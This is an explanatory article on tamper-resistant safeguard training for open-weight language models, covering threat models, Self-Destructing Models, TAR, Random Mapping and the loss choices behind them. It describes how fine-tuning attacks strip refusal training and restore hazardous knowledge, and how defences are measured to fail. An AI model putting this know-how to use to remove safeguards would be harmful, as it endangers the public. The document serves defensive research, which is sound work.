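# Tamper-resistant safeguard training: preparing open-weight models for fine-tuning attacks by simulating them

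## What is being defended, and who moves first?

Tamper-resistant safeguard training is a family of methods for hardening a language model before its developer publishes the parameters. The developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the parameters so that the safeguards still work after an attack, or so that removing them also ruins the model for the attacker. Researchers have worked on such methods since 2022.

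A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers (billions of them, in most current models) it uses to predict what comes next in a passage of text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The standard definition of open source also requires the data recipe, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes it. An attacker who has the weights does not need the recipe.

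A company that serves a model through a website can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that none of this applies once the weights are open, and that safeguards inside the weights are among the few that remain. Some developers now take this into account when testing. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires every candidate for open release to be tested without service-level safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The policy file was no longer on DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report. Testing a model with the filters off is still a milder test than letting someone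 retrain it.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. If those gaps hold, a capability that a closed developer restricts today with filters and account bans will be available in downloadable weights within a year.

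### How fine-tuning changes a model

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. The usual loss for a language model is the average of $-\log p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Write $\theta$ for the whole list of weights and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ records, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little the other way, many times over:

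$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The trainer computes each update, or step, from a small batch of examples. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size, and an optimiser such as AdamW rescales the gradient before applying it.

Pretraining runs this procedure from random weights over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues from the finished weights with a far smaller dataset, and it is how most people adapt a model to their own use. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ of size 4,096 by 16 and $A$ of size 16 by 4,096, only about 131,000 numbers need training, less than one percent. The memory for gradients shrinks in proportion, so people with modest hardware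 can fine-tune a model. In *TamperBench*, a standard test suite for this field, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count LoRA among the methods that make tampering increasingly accessible. They define tampering as any change to a model's weights or to its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A tampering attack is such a change made to remove safeguards.

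### Two kinds of safeguard

A refusal safeguard is training that makes a model decline harmful requests, even if it knows how to answer them. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on human preferences between a refusal and a compliant answer. A knowledge restriction is meant to leave the model without the hazardous knowledge. It requires a forget set, which covers what the model should not know, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. Training lowers the model's performance on the forget set while holding it steady on the retain set.

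Fine-tuning easily removes ordinary refusal safeguards, probably because refusal training leaves the model's knowledge from pretraining in place. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers' fine-tuning often removes the refusal and teaches the model little that is new. Refusal training makes a harmful answer less probable than a refusal. Reversing that takes a few training steps on examples of compliance, whereas teaching a model chemistry would take a great deal of text. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals unintentionally.

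In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced the defence TAR, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowledge restriction holds up better. They compared TAR with other methods, including RMU, an earlier technique that pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text toward random noise. They measured hazardous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, on which random guessing scores 25%. The last column averages results from about two dozen fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

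| WMDP accuracy (%) | No safeguard | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 |

RMU brought the scores close to random guessing and had little effect elsewhere (in the biosecurity case, accuracy on unrelated subjects fell from 67.3% to 65.8%). The attacks then restored between 75 and 91 percent of the lost accuracy. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an attack uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights or taught it again. Qi and colleagues lean toward the first explanation, because in their experiments, methods described as unlearning information often left it easy to recover.

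### The threat model

A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants and can do. Most of this research shares a threat model that gives the attacker broad powers. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) give the attacker the released weights and full control over everything that follows: the training data, loss, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. The defender can do nothing after release.

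The attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable, because a compliant model that has lost its fluency or reasoning is of little help to anyone planning harm. A defence can therefore work by preventing either the compliance or the capability. Zloczower and colleagues call the first approach anchoring (harmful fine-tuning should fail) and the second self-destruction (it should succeed only by ruining the model's general ability).

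The attacker's budget must have some limit, since an attacker with unlimited resources could train a dangerous model from scratch. For this reason, Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the compute that pretraining took. They give 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable budget. At 32 examples per step and a few hundred tokens per example, 500 steps cover a few million tokens, while pretraining covers trillions, so an attacker can exceed the example budget a hundredfold and still be far below the limit.

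Whether a defence works also depends on whose behaviour it must withstand. Qi and colleagues separate the average-case question of whether a typical user will strip the safeguards by accident from the worst-case question of whether any adversary can strip them on purpose. The worst case matters most where a single success could be catastrophic. Qi and colleagues also suggest making more modest security claims, modelled on the ratings used for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for fifteen minutes. Such a claim is useful as long as nobody assumes it holds beyond the tested limits.

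### The defender as first mover

Game theorists call a contest a Stackelberg game when one side commits and the other sees the commitment before acting. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a market where one firm fixes its output and a rival then chooses its own. Here the defender releasing weights is the leader, who commits first, and the attacker is the follower, who responds. The follower's most successful reply to a given commitment is called the best response.

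A leader should plan backwards by working out the follower's best response to each possible commitment, then choosing the commitment whose best response does the least damage. To see why, suppose a developer has two candidate models. The entries are invented numbers for safety after an attack, from 0 to 1.

| | Short attack | Long attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

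A developer who tests only the short attack will release Model 1. The attacker, who has time to examine the model, will then use the long attack, and safety will drop to 0.2. A developer who first works out the attacker's best response to each model will release Model 2, which has a safety of 0.5 under that response. Averaging over the two attacks would not help the developer choose, because both models average 0.55.

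The same reasoning in symbols runs as follows. The defender picks weights $\theta$. The attacker picks a procedure $a$ from a set $A$ of affordable attacks and ends up with new weights $a(\theta)$. Let $S$ measure the safety of a model and $U$ its usefulness. The defender would like to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{a \in A}\; S(a(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\theta) \ge u$$

Read from the inside out, the formula has the attacker look for the attack that leaves safety lowest, and the defender look for the weights that keep this lowest value as high as possible. The constraint is that the released model's usefulness may not fall below the floor $u$. Because $A$ includes the option of doing nothing, worst-case safety can never be higher than the safety of the released model itself, so the formula already requires the model to be safe at release.

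To account for the attacker's need for a capable model, we count only attacks with $U(a(\theta)) \ge v$, where $v \le u$ is the least capability the attacker will accept. A self-destructing model then scores well if every attack that makes it harmful also reduces its capability below $v$.

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution of a second, inner one. The defender must solve the attacker's problem for each candidate $\theta$ to evaluate it, and the attacker's best response may change when $\theta$ changes. Nobody can solve the bilevel problem exactly for a language model.

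The set $A$ is the first obstacle. It contains every dataset, loss, optimiser and schedule within the budget, including ones that no one has thought of yet. A defender can search only some smaller collection $A'$, and the minimum over a part is never lower than the minimum over the whole:

$$\min_{a \in A'} S(a(\theta)) \;\ge\; \min_{a \in A} S(a(\theta))$$

So every finite test of a defence gives a figure that is either right or too flattering.

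Even a single known attack causes trouble. Suppose that it consists of $K$ steps of gradient descent on a harmful loss $L_h$ with learning rate $\alpha$. It starts at $\phi_0 = \theta$, applies $\phi_{k+1} = \phi_k - \alpha \nabla L_h(\phi_k)$, and ends at $a(\theta) = \phi_K$. To improve $\theta$ by gradient descent, the defender needs to know how a small change in the released weights would alter safety at the end of the attack. By the chain rule, treating $S$ as differentiable,

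$$\nabla_\theta S(\phi_K) = (I - \alpha H_0)(I - \alpha H_1)\cdots(I - \alpha H_{K-1})\,\nabla S(\phi_K)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_h$ at step $k$. For a model with 8 billion weights, each $H_k$ has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Software can multiply by such a matrix without ever writing it out, but doing so requires the weights from every step of the attack. At two bytes per weight, 500 steps make 500 copies of 16 gigabytes each, or 8 terabytes, for one update against one attack. Recomputing the copies when needed saves the memory and costs time. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that differentiating through the attack may be infeasible and use an approximation in TAR.

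The last difficulty is with $S$ itself. The measures that people care about, such as the share of test questions answered correctly, change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient for training. Defenders train on a smooth substitute and hope that improving it also improves the real measure.

### Measuring success

The usual measure of knowledge restriction is WMDP accuracy before and after the attack. The closer it is to 25%, the score expected from guessing, the better the defense. In the table above, an unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 45 points above guessing in biosecurity but only 21 to 23 points above it in the other two fields, so a ten-point rise means more in chemistry than in biology. WMDP is a proxy by design, because its questions test expert knowledge near the hazardous material and leave out the material itself. Qi and colleagues observed cases where WMDP accuracy did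 not reflect whether a model had lost a category of weapons knowledge. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, since a model might fail multiple-choice questions and still write out the answer when asked another way.

Refusal safeguards are measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. The requests come from a fixed collection such as HarmBench, and an automated judge, often another language model, usually decides whether each response fulfils the request. Tamirisa and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its ordinary refusal training reached an average attack success rate of 72.5% after five fine-tuning attacks. Some evaluators prefer a graded score such as StrongREJECT, which rates each response between 0 and 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

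Neither kind of figure is very informative without a measure of the model's general capability. Evaluators measure general capability with broad tests such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, or with graded conversations. The retain set in a WMDP experiment is typically MMLU minus the subjects closest to the restricted field.

The simplest reason for the requirement, given by Tamirisa and colleagues, is that a developer could otherwise overwrite all the weights with random noise. The resulting model would score 25% on WMDP, fulfil no harmful request and resist every attack within the attacker's budget, but it would also be useless to everybody else. The floor $u$ in the formula above rules this out. Lesser damage raises the same issue to a smaller degree. If a defence lowers general ability by ten points, some of its safety comes from making the model worse at everything, and a fair comparison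 has to report that loss.

Capability also needs measuring after the attack, because an attack can damage the abilities that would make a model dangerous. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, falls by no more than 10% relative to the untampered model. Without that rule, their search found models that looked very harmful by the safety score but had lost much of their dangerous ability. With it, each of the 21 open-weight models they tested, including five with added defences, still had at least one attack that raised its StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

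The 10% threshold is a convention, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may not always need to preserve capability to succeed. Someone who wants help with one narrow task could tolerate a model that is now poor at history and law. For that attacker, $v$ is low, or $U$ should measure something other than performance on a general exam, so a self-destruction defence that looks strong on MMLU may offer less protection.

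## How did self-destructing models block a task?

The idea of hardening a language model against simulated fine-tuning attacks goes back to *Self-Destructing Models*, a 2022 machine-learning workshop paper by Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues. Later work usually cites the 2023 version, which lists Henderson first. That version received an honourable mention for best student paper at a conference on AI and ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them*.

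Mitchell and colleagues worried that pretraining makes almost every later task easier, harmful or not. A government could adapt a pretrained language model to identify dissidents, and a pretrained drug-discovery system could help someone design a neurotoxin. The usual remedies restrict access to the model, for example through a paid interface or a licence. They wanted to see whether a developer could release the weights and still prevent pretraining from helping with one chosen task.

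### Task blocking and its two costs

Task blocking means training a model so that it is hard to adapt to a particular harmful task but stays good at the tasks its developer wants. Mitchell and colleagues call the resulting model self-destructing. They measure the difficulty by how many examples and how much computation the adaptation takes, because a pretrained model saves its user both.

Data cost matters when examples of the harmful task are scarce. Let $D_n$ be a set of $n$ such examples, $A$ the attacker's set of fine-tuning procedures, and $M$ the accuracy on the harmful task after fine-tuning. Write $\theta$ for the released weights and $\theta_r$ for random weights in a network of the same design. The few-shot improvement from having the released model is

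$$E_n(\theta) = \max_{a \in A} M\big(a(\theta, D_n)\big) \;-\; \max_{a \in A} M\big(a(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

Both terms assume that the attacker finds the best available procedure. If 50 examples bring an ordinary pretrained model to 75% accuracy and a randomly initialised one to 60%, the improvement is 15 percentage points. The defender tries to reduce the improvement, averaged over several dataset sizes, to zero or below.

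Compute cost matters when examples are plentiful. A randomly initialised model might then learn the task too, and the pretrained model only saves time. If $C(\theta, p)$ is the computation needed to reach performance $p$ from the weights $\theta$, the saving is

$$E_p(\theta) = C(\theta_r, p) - C(\theta, p)$$

Again the defender aims for zero or less. Mitchell and colleagues left this measure for later work and tested only data cost.

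Zero is a natural target because an attacker can always discard the released weights and start from random ones, so making the released weights worse than random gains the defender nothing further. This holds only if a random start is the attacker's next-best option. If someone else has published a comparable model without the blocking, the attacker will fine-tune that one instead, and the defender's work won't hinder them.

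### Turning fast learning around

The training method comes from meta-learning, which trains a model so that it will learn well later. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a technique known as MAML. Finn is also a co-author of *Self-Destructing Models*. MAML takes one or more gradient steps on a task, measures the loss that remains, and then adjusts the starting weights to make that remaining loss smaller. For a single step on each of several tasks with losses $L_i$, the objective is

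$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

The inner loop adapts the model to a task, and the outer loop uses the result to update the starting weights. Repeating both over many tasks produces a model that is easy to fine-tune.

Mitchell and colleagues kept the two loops and reversed the sign for the harmful task, so that the outer loop raises the loss that remains after fine-tuning. A standard approximation for small $\alpha$ shows what this does:

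$$L\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)\big) \approx L(\theta) - \alpha\,\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2$$

MAML minimises the right-hand side, which favours starting weights with a steep gradient, where one step lowers the loss a lot. A defender wants the right-hand side to be large, which requires a high harmful loss and a shallow gradient. For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and there are two candidate sets of weights. The first has a harmful loss of 0.69 and a gradient of length 1, and the second has a loss of 0.65 and a gradient of length 0.1. After one step of the attack, their losses are about 0.59 and 0.649. The second set resists the attack better, but a defender who checks only the released model will choose the first because its loss starts higher.

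An older technique, adversarial censoring, has this weakness. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trained one network to convert its input into a representation (a list of numbers that summarises it) and a second network, the adversary, to predict a sensitive attribute such as gender from that list. Training the first network to make those predictions fail removes information about the attribute. Edwards and Storkey wanted fair decisions and images free of private details, and neither goal requires defending against a user who retrains the first network. With open weights, any attacker can retrain it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore used adversarial censoring as their main baseline.

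### One round of training

The paper's own method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), combines the adversary with the two loops. It treats the model as a feature extractor with weights $\theta$, followed by a head, a small final layer that turns features into a prediction. There is one head for the desired task and another, $w$, for the simulated attacker, which is a fine-tuning procedure the defender runs during training to imitate a real attacker. Each round of training goes as follows.

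1. Sample a fine-tuning procedure from a set $A'$ that approximates the attacker's options. In this work the set contained ordinary fine-tuning with close to the best settings, such as $K$ steps of the Adam optimiser.
2. Run the $K$ inner steps on harmful-task data, starting from $\theta$, $w$ and a learning rate $\alpha$. Keep the attacked weights $\phi_k$ and the attacked head $w_k$ from every step.
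3. Measure the harmful loss $L_h(\phi_k, w_k)$ after each step, on a separately sampled batch.
4. Measure the desired-task loss $L_d(\theta)$ on the weights as they were before the simulated attack.
5. Update $\theta$ to reduce $L_d(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_h(\phi_k, w_k)$.
6. Update $w$ and $\alpha$ to reduce the average harmful loss, which makes the next simulated attack stronger. Update the desired task's head as well.

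The defender averages over all $K$ steps to try to block short attacks as well as long ones. The term $L_d$ discourages it from wrecking the entire network, which is the easiest way to raise the harmful loss. The head and learning rate are learned because a simulated attacker that began each round with a poor head or a badly chosen learning rate would fail for that reason alone, and its failure would not be evidence about the weights.

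Zloczower and colleagues class self-destructing models as an anchoring method, despite the name, because they are meant to make the harmful training fail. Some later defences for language models fit the name better.

### Why a wrong answer can leak the right one

Raising the harmful loss can fail to block a task with only two possible labels, because an attacker can turn a classifier that is always wrong into one that is always right by swapping the labels. Suppose the blocked model gives the correct label a probability of 0.05. Its loss is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$, which makes the defense look successful. After a swap, the correct label has a probability of 0.95 and the loss is about 0.05.

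Without calibration, the outer loop would move toward such flipped answers because they have the highest loss. Mitchell and colleagues prevented this by calibrating the simulated attacker's predictions before measuring the loss in step 3. The calibration multiplies the model's two output scores by a matrix with entries between $-1$ and $1$, chosen to give the lowest harmful loss on the batch. One permitted matrix swaps the two scores, which undoes the flip. Another is all zeros, which gives both labels a probability of one half and a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

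The calibrated loss can therefore never exceed 0.69. It reaches that value only if no permitted reweighting of the scores does better than a coin toss, so the defender can no longer raise the loss by making confident errors and has to remove usable information. In the experiment, calibration improved blocking only modestly on average, so flipped labels were probably a smaller problem in practice than in theory.

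### The experiment

The test used biographies from the *Bias in Bios* dataset, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built to study gender bias in automated hiring. It holds 397,340 short online biographies of people in 28 occupations, each with a binary gender label taken from its pronouns. Mitchell and colleagues used identifying a person's profession as the desired task and identifying their gender as the blocked one. They chose the pair mainly as a demonstration, though they note that a state could persecute a minority by identifying its members automatically.

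A randomly initialised model could learn to identify gender from the original text with over 90% accuracy after seeing ten examples, presumably by reading the pronouns, so pretraining gave almost no advantage to block. Mitchell and colleagues replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their", which made the task hard enough for pretraining to help.

The text still contained clues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that occupation classifiers remained biased even after they deleted first names and gendered pronouns, and that the bias followed the gender imbalance of each occupation. Features that help a model recognise a nurse or a surgeon therefore carry some information about gender, and a defender probably cannot remove all of it without harming the desired task. This is a good reason to compare the blocked model with a randomly initialised model, which can learn the same clues,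 rather than with random guessing.

The model was BERT-tiny, a small version of BERT, which is a language model that people mostly use to classify text rather than write it. *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT-tiny has two layers and 4.4 million weights, compared with 110 million weights for the standard version. The bilevel problem is feasible at that size because storing the weights from 16 inner steps takes about 280 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so a defender can differentiate through the whole simulated attack.

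After 50,000 steps of MLAC training, Mitchell and colleagues attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies. For each dataset size, they ran 50 trials, using software to search for the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to freeze. They repeated each search six times with different random seeds and examples, for a total of 300 runs per dataset size. They also let the attacker choose settings based on accuracy on the full evaluation set, which a real attacker with 20 examples would not have.

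At every dataset size, the blocked model had nearly the same gender accuracy as a randomly initialised model after the same attack. Attackers fine-tuned the adversarially censored model about as successfully as an ordinary BERT-tiny. Adversarial censoring is equivalent to MLAC with $K = 0$ and no calibration, and calibration mattered little, so the difference must come mostly from the inner loop. A comparison of $K = 0$, 4 and 16 supports this. Training with 16 inner steps was enough to bring results close to those of the randomly initialised model, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps.

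That last result is encouraging for anyone who lacks the compute to simulate long attacks, but the small datasets probably help explain it. At a batch size of 32, a 1,000-step attack on 200 biographies repeats each one 160 times, so the extra steps give the attacker more computation but no new information. The experiment did not include an attacker with thousands of examples, who could use 1,000 steps very differently.

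The blocked model also kept its accuracy on the profession task, and beat an ordinary BERT-tiny that had learned the task from a few examples. Mitchell and colleagues expected this, since MLAC trains directly on that task. They did not test whether an honest user could still fine-tune the blocked model for some other purpose, though allowing such fine-tuning is much of the reason for releasing weights.

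### One small model, one task, one known harm

BERT-tiny has about 1,800 times fewer weights than the 8-billion-weight models in later experiments, and its blocked task has only two possible answers. Fulfilling a harmful request means writing a long text, and the loss on that text has no natural ceiling like the 0.69 of a calibrated binary classifier. When Tamirisa and colleagues later adapted MLAC to language models, they had to cap the loss because training diverged otherwise.

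The real attackers also closely resembled the simulated one. They used gradient-based fine-tuning and drew their examples from the same collection of biographies as the defender. The questions Mitchell and colleagues leave for later work include attacks that train small added layers and blocking that carries over to related datasets. In Stackelberg game terms, they had found weights that did well against the best response in a narrow set $A'$, with an unusually thorough search of that set.

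Finally, MLAC requires the defender to identify the harm and have a labelled dataset for the task to be blocked. Here, the defender's dataset was far larger than any attacker's. Mitchell and colleagues compare this approach to red-teaming, in which a developer plays the adversary to find and fix particular dangers before release. If nobody had thought of a harm, there would be no dataset for it, so the outer loop would have no loss to raise.

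## How does tamper-resistant training (TAR) work, step by step?

Two years after *Self-Destructing Models*, Tamirisa and colleagues applied the same idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a far larger model than BERT-tiny. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), keeps MLAC's inner and outer loops. It replaces MLAC's loss, which works poorly on text, and MLAC's way of computing the outer update, which would take too much computing power for a model this size. Before the loops, TAR adds a stage in which the developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering.

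### Stage one: an ordinary safeguard

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already declines many harmful requests, so the refusal version of TAR builds on the model's existing safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues designed a technique called Random Mapping for knowledge restriction.

While a language model processes a passage, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds something to that list. Researchers call these lists the residual stream. In Llama-3-8B each list has 4,096 entries, so we can picture it as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Random Mapping gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed random arrow. It then trains the model so that, on forget-set text, the residual stream at every layer lines up with the arrow for the token at that position:

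$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[1-\big|\cos\big(h_\theta(x),\,r(x)\big)\big|\Big]+L_{\text{LM}}(\theta;D_r)$$

Here $x$ is a passage from the forget set $D_f$, $h_\theta(x)$ is its residual stream, $r(x)$ is the matching set of random arrows, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way, $-1$ when they point in opposite directions, and 0 when they are at right angles. The last term is the usual language-modelling loss on the retain set $D_r$, which discourages damage to the model's other abilities. Unrelated arrows in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles (their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.012), so the bracketed term starts near 0.99, and training pushes it toward zero.

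The target vector depends only on the token, so "cell" has the same target in every forget-set passage, whatever words surround it. If a model matched these targets exactly, its residual stream would contain no information about the context, and it could do little better than guess the next word from the current one. Training falls short of this, and an attacker can undo Random Mapping by fine-tuning about as easily as they can undo RMU. Stage two trains the model to resist that fine-tuning.

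### What stage two optimises

Stage two runs the inner and outer loops. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A'}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(a(\theta);D_{\text{TR}}\big)\Big]+\lambda_r\,L_r(\theta;D_r)$$

As before, $A'$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $a(\theta)$ is the list of weights after the attack $a$. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe. The developer computes it on $D_{\text{TR}}$, a set of examples that the simulated attacker has not trained on. The retain loss $L_r$ measures damage to the unattacked model on the retain set. $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_r$ set how much each loss counts.

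TAR's objective differs in two ways from the ideal problem, in which the defender moves first and prepares for the worst attack. First, TAR minimises an average over simulated attacks, which can still look good if five of six attacks fail and the sixth removes the safeguard. Second, the ideal problem sets a minimum level of usefulness for the model, while TAR only penalises losing usefulness. The developer must therefore choose the two weights and then check how capable the resulting model is.

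The objective also has no term for the model's safety before an attack, since every simulated attack lasts at least one step. A model could in principle do well on this objective and still answer hazardous questions on release, becoming safer only after fine-tuning. Stage one addresses this problem, and Tamirisa and colleagues describe it as crucial to the model's safety before an attack.

The retain loss has two parts:

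$$L_r(\theta;D_r)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The first is the language-modelling loss again. The second is the squared distance between the model's residual stream and that of a frozen reference model on the same harmless text. The language-modelling loss constrains only the final prediction, while the distance term also constrains the intermediate activations. In Tamirisa and colleagues' equation, the reference model is the model after stage one, but in their pseudocode it is the original model. The choice could matter a little, because Random Mapping already reduces the model's general ability somewhat.

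### Getting a gradient through an attack

The exact gradient of the tamper-resistance loss contains the long product of matrices that makes differentiating through an attack so expensive.

TAR avoids the product by writing the attack as a displacement, $a(\theta)=\theta+\Delta$, and treating $\Delta$ as a constant. Under that assumption, moving the starting weights by some small amount moves the attacked weights by exactly the same amount, and the gradient simplifies to

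$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}\big(a(\theta)\big)\;\approx\;\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\phi)\Big|_{\phi=a(\theta)}$$

The developer computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. For example, if an attack moves one weight from 0.30 to 0.34, TAR measures the slope of the tamper-resistance loss at 0.34. If the loss rises with the weight there, TAR lowers the original weight slightly below 0.30, on the assumption that the next attack will then end slightly below 0.34.

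This is a first-order approximation, since it ignores second derivatives. It comes from meta-learning, where Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, analysed the first-order version of MAML. In a standard test of learning to classify images from five examples per class, accuracy was 63.15% with the approximation and 63.11% with the full gradient. This is only weak evidence that the approximation works well for TAR, which simulates longer training runs and aims to make them fail.

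Nichol and colleagues also explain why the tamper-resistance loss needs separate data. When they trained a model to learn handwritten characters quickly, the first-order method worked well for up to four inner steps but got worse from the fifth step on, when the batch used for the outer update began to repeat examples from earlier in the run. They suggest that once a model has trained on an example, the gradient for that example contains little useful information. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore split each forget dataset, giving 80% to the simulated attackers and keeping 20% for the tamper-resistance loss.

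### Entropy or cross-entropy?

The attacker fine-tunes by lowering the usual language-modelling loss, which is also called cross-entropy. An obvious defence is to make that same number as high as possible after the attack, as MLAC does. TAR instead maximises the entropy of the model's predictions on hazardous text. For one prediction, entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{v} p_v\log p_v$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and $p_v$ is its predicted probability. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of a single token, and highest when it considers all tokens equally likely. The tamper-resistance loss is $-H$, averaged over the text, so minimising the loss maximises the entropy.

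The difference is easiest to see with a vocabulary of only four tokens.

| Prediction | Probability of correct token | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.17 |
| No idea | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Maximising cross-entropy favours the confident wrong prediction. As with MLAC's flipped labels, that prediction may still depend on information about the right answer, since the model has to avoid the correct token. If the defender maximises entropy instead, the best outcome is the bottom row, where the output contains no information about the answer. The entropy formula doesn't include the correct token, so training is less likely to preserve that knowledge in reversed form.

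Entropy also has a maximum, which for Llama-3-8B's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is $\ln 128{,}256\approx 11.76$. (The ceiling of 0.69 in MLAC's gender experiment was the maximum for two labels, $\ln 2$.) Cross-entropy has no maximum, so training that maximises it can diverge.

Without a ceiling on the loss, a defender can also get a high average by raising the attacker's loss only at the start of the attack. Suppose the developer measures the attacker's loss 16 times during a run. If the loss is 100 at the first two measurements and 1 at the other fourteen, the average is 13.4. By this measure, the defender does better than with a steady loss of 11.76, even though the attacker ends the run with a working model.

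Tamirisa and colleagues observed this pattern in their experiments. When they maximised cross-entropy, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again, with later steps hardly affected. This happened even though they had capped the loss to remove the incentive for extreme values. When they maximised entropy instead, the simulated attacker's progress eventually stalled across all 64 steps, and the outer loop was more stable. They describe the goal as keeping the attacker's loss flat at a high value, since raising just the starting point sets the attacker back only briefly.

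Both losses depend only on the model's output, so a model can give every token the same probability while its earlier layers still contain useful information about biology, which another attack might recover.

### A different loss for refusals

High entropy doesn't suit a refusal safeguard, because a good refusal is a fluent sentence. In the refusal version of TAR, the developer wants the attacked model to prefer declining over complying, so the tamper-resistance loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains language models on pairs of better and worse responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

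Let $x$ be a harmful request, $y_r$ a refusal and $y_h$ a harmful answer. Write $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with attacked weights $\phi$ gives to the response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability under a frozen reference model. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad z=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}$$

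where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a change in probability. The margin $z$ is positive if the refusal has gained more probability than the harmful answer, relative to the reference model.

Take $\beta=0.1$. If the attacked model matches the reference, $z=0$ and the loss is 0.69. If an attack multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by $e^{20}$ and that of the refusal by $e^{-10}$, then $z=-3$ and the loss is 3.05. If it instead multiplies the probability of the refusal by $e^{10}$ and that of the harmful answer by $e^{-20}$, then $z=3$ and the loss is 0.05. Such large factors are possible because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

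The gradient of this loss raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$, which is 0.95 in the case where the attack succeeded and 0.05 where it failed. Training therefore concentrates on requests where the attack succeeds.

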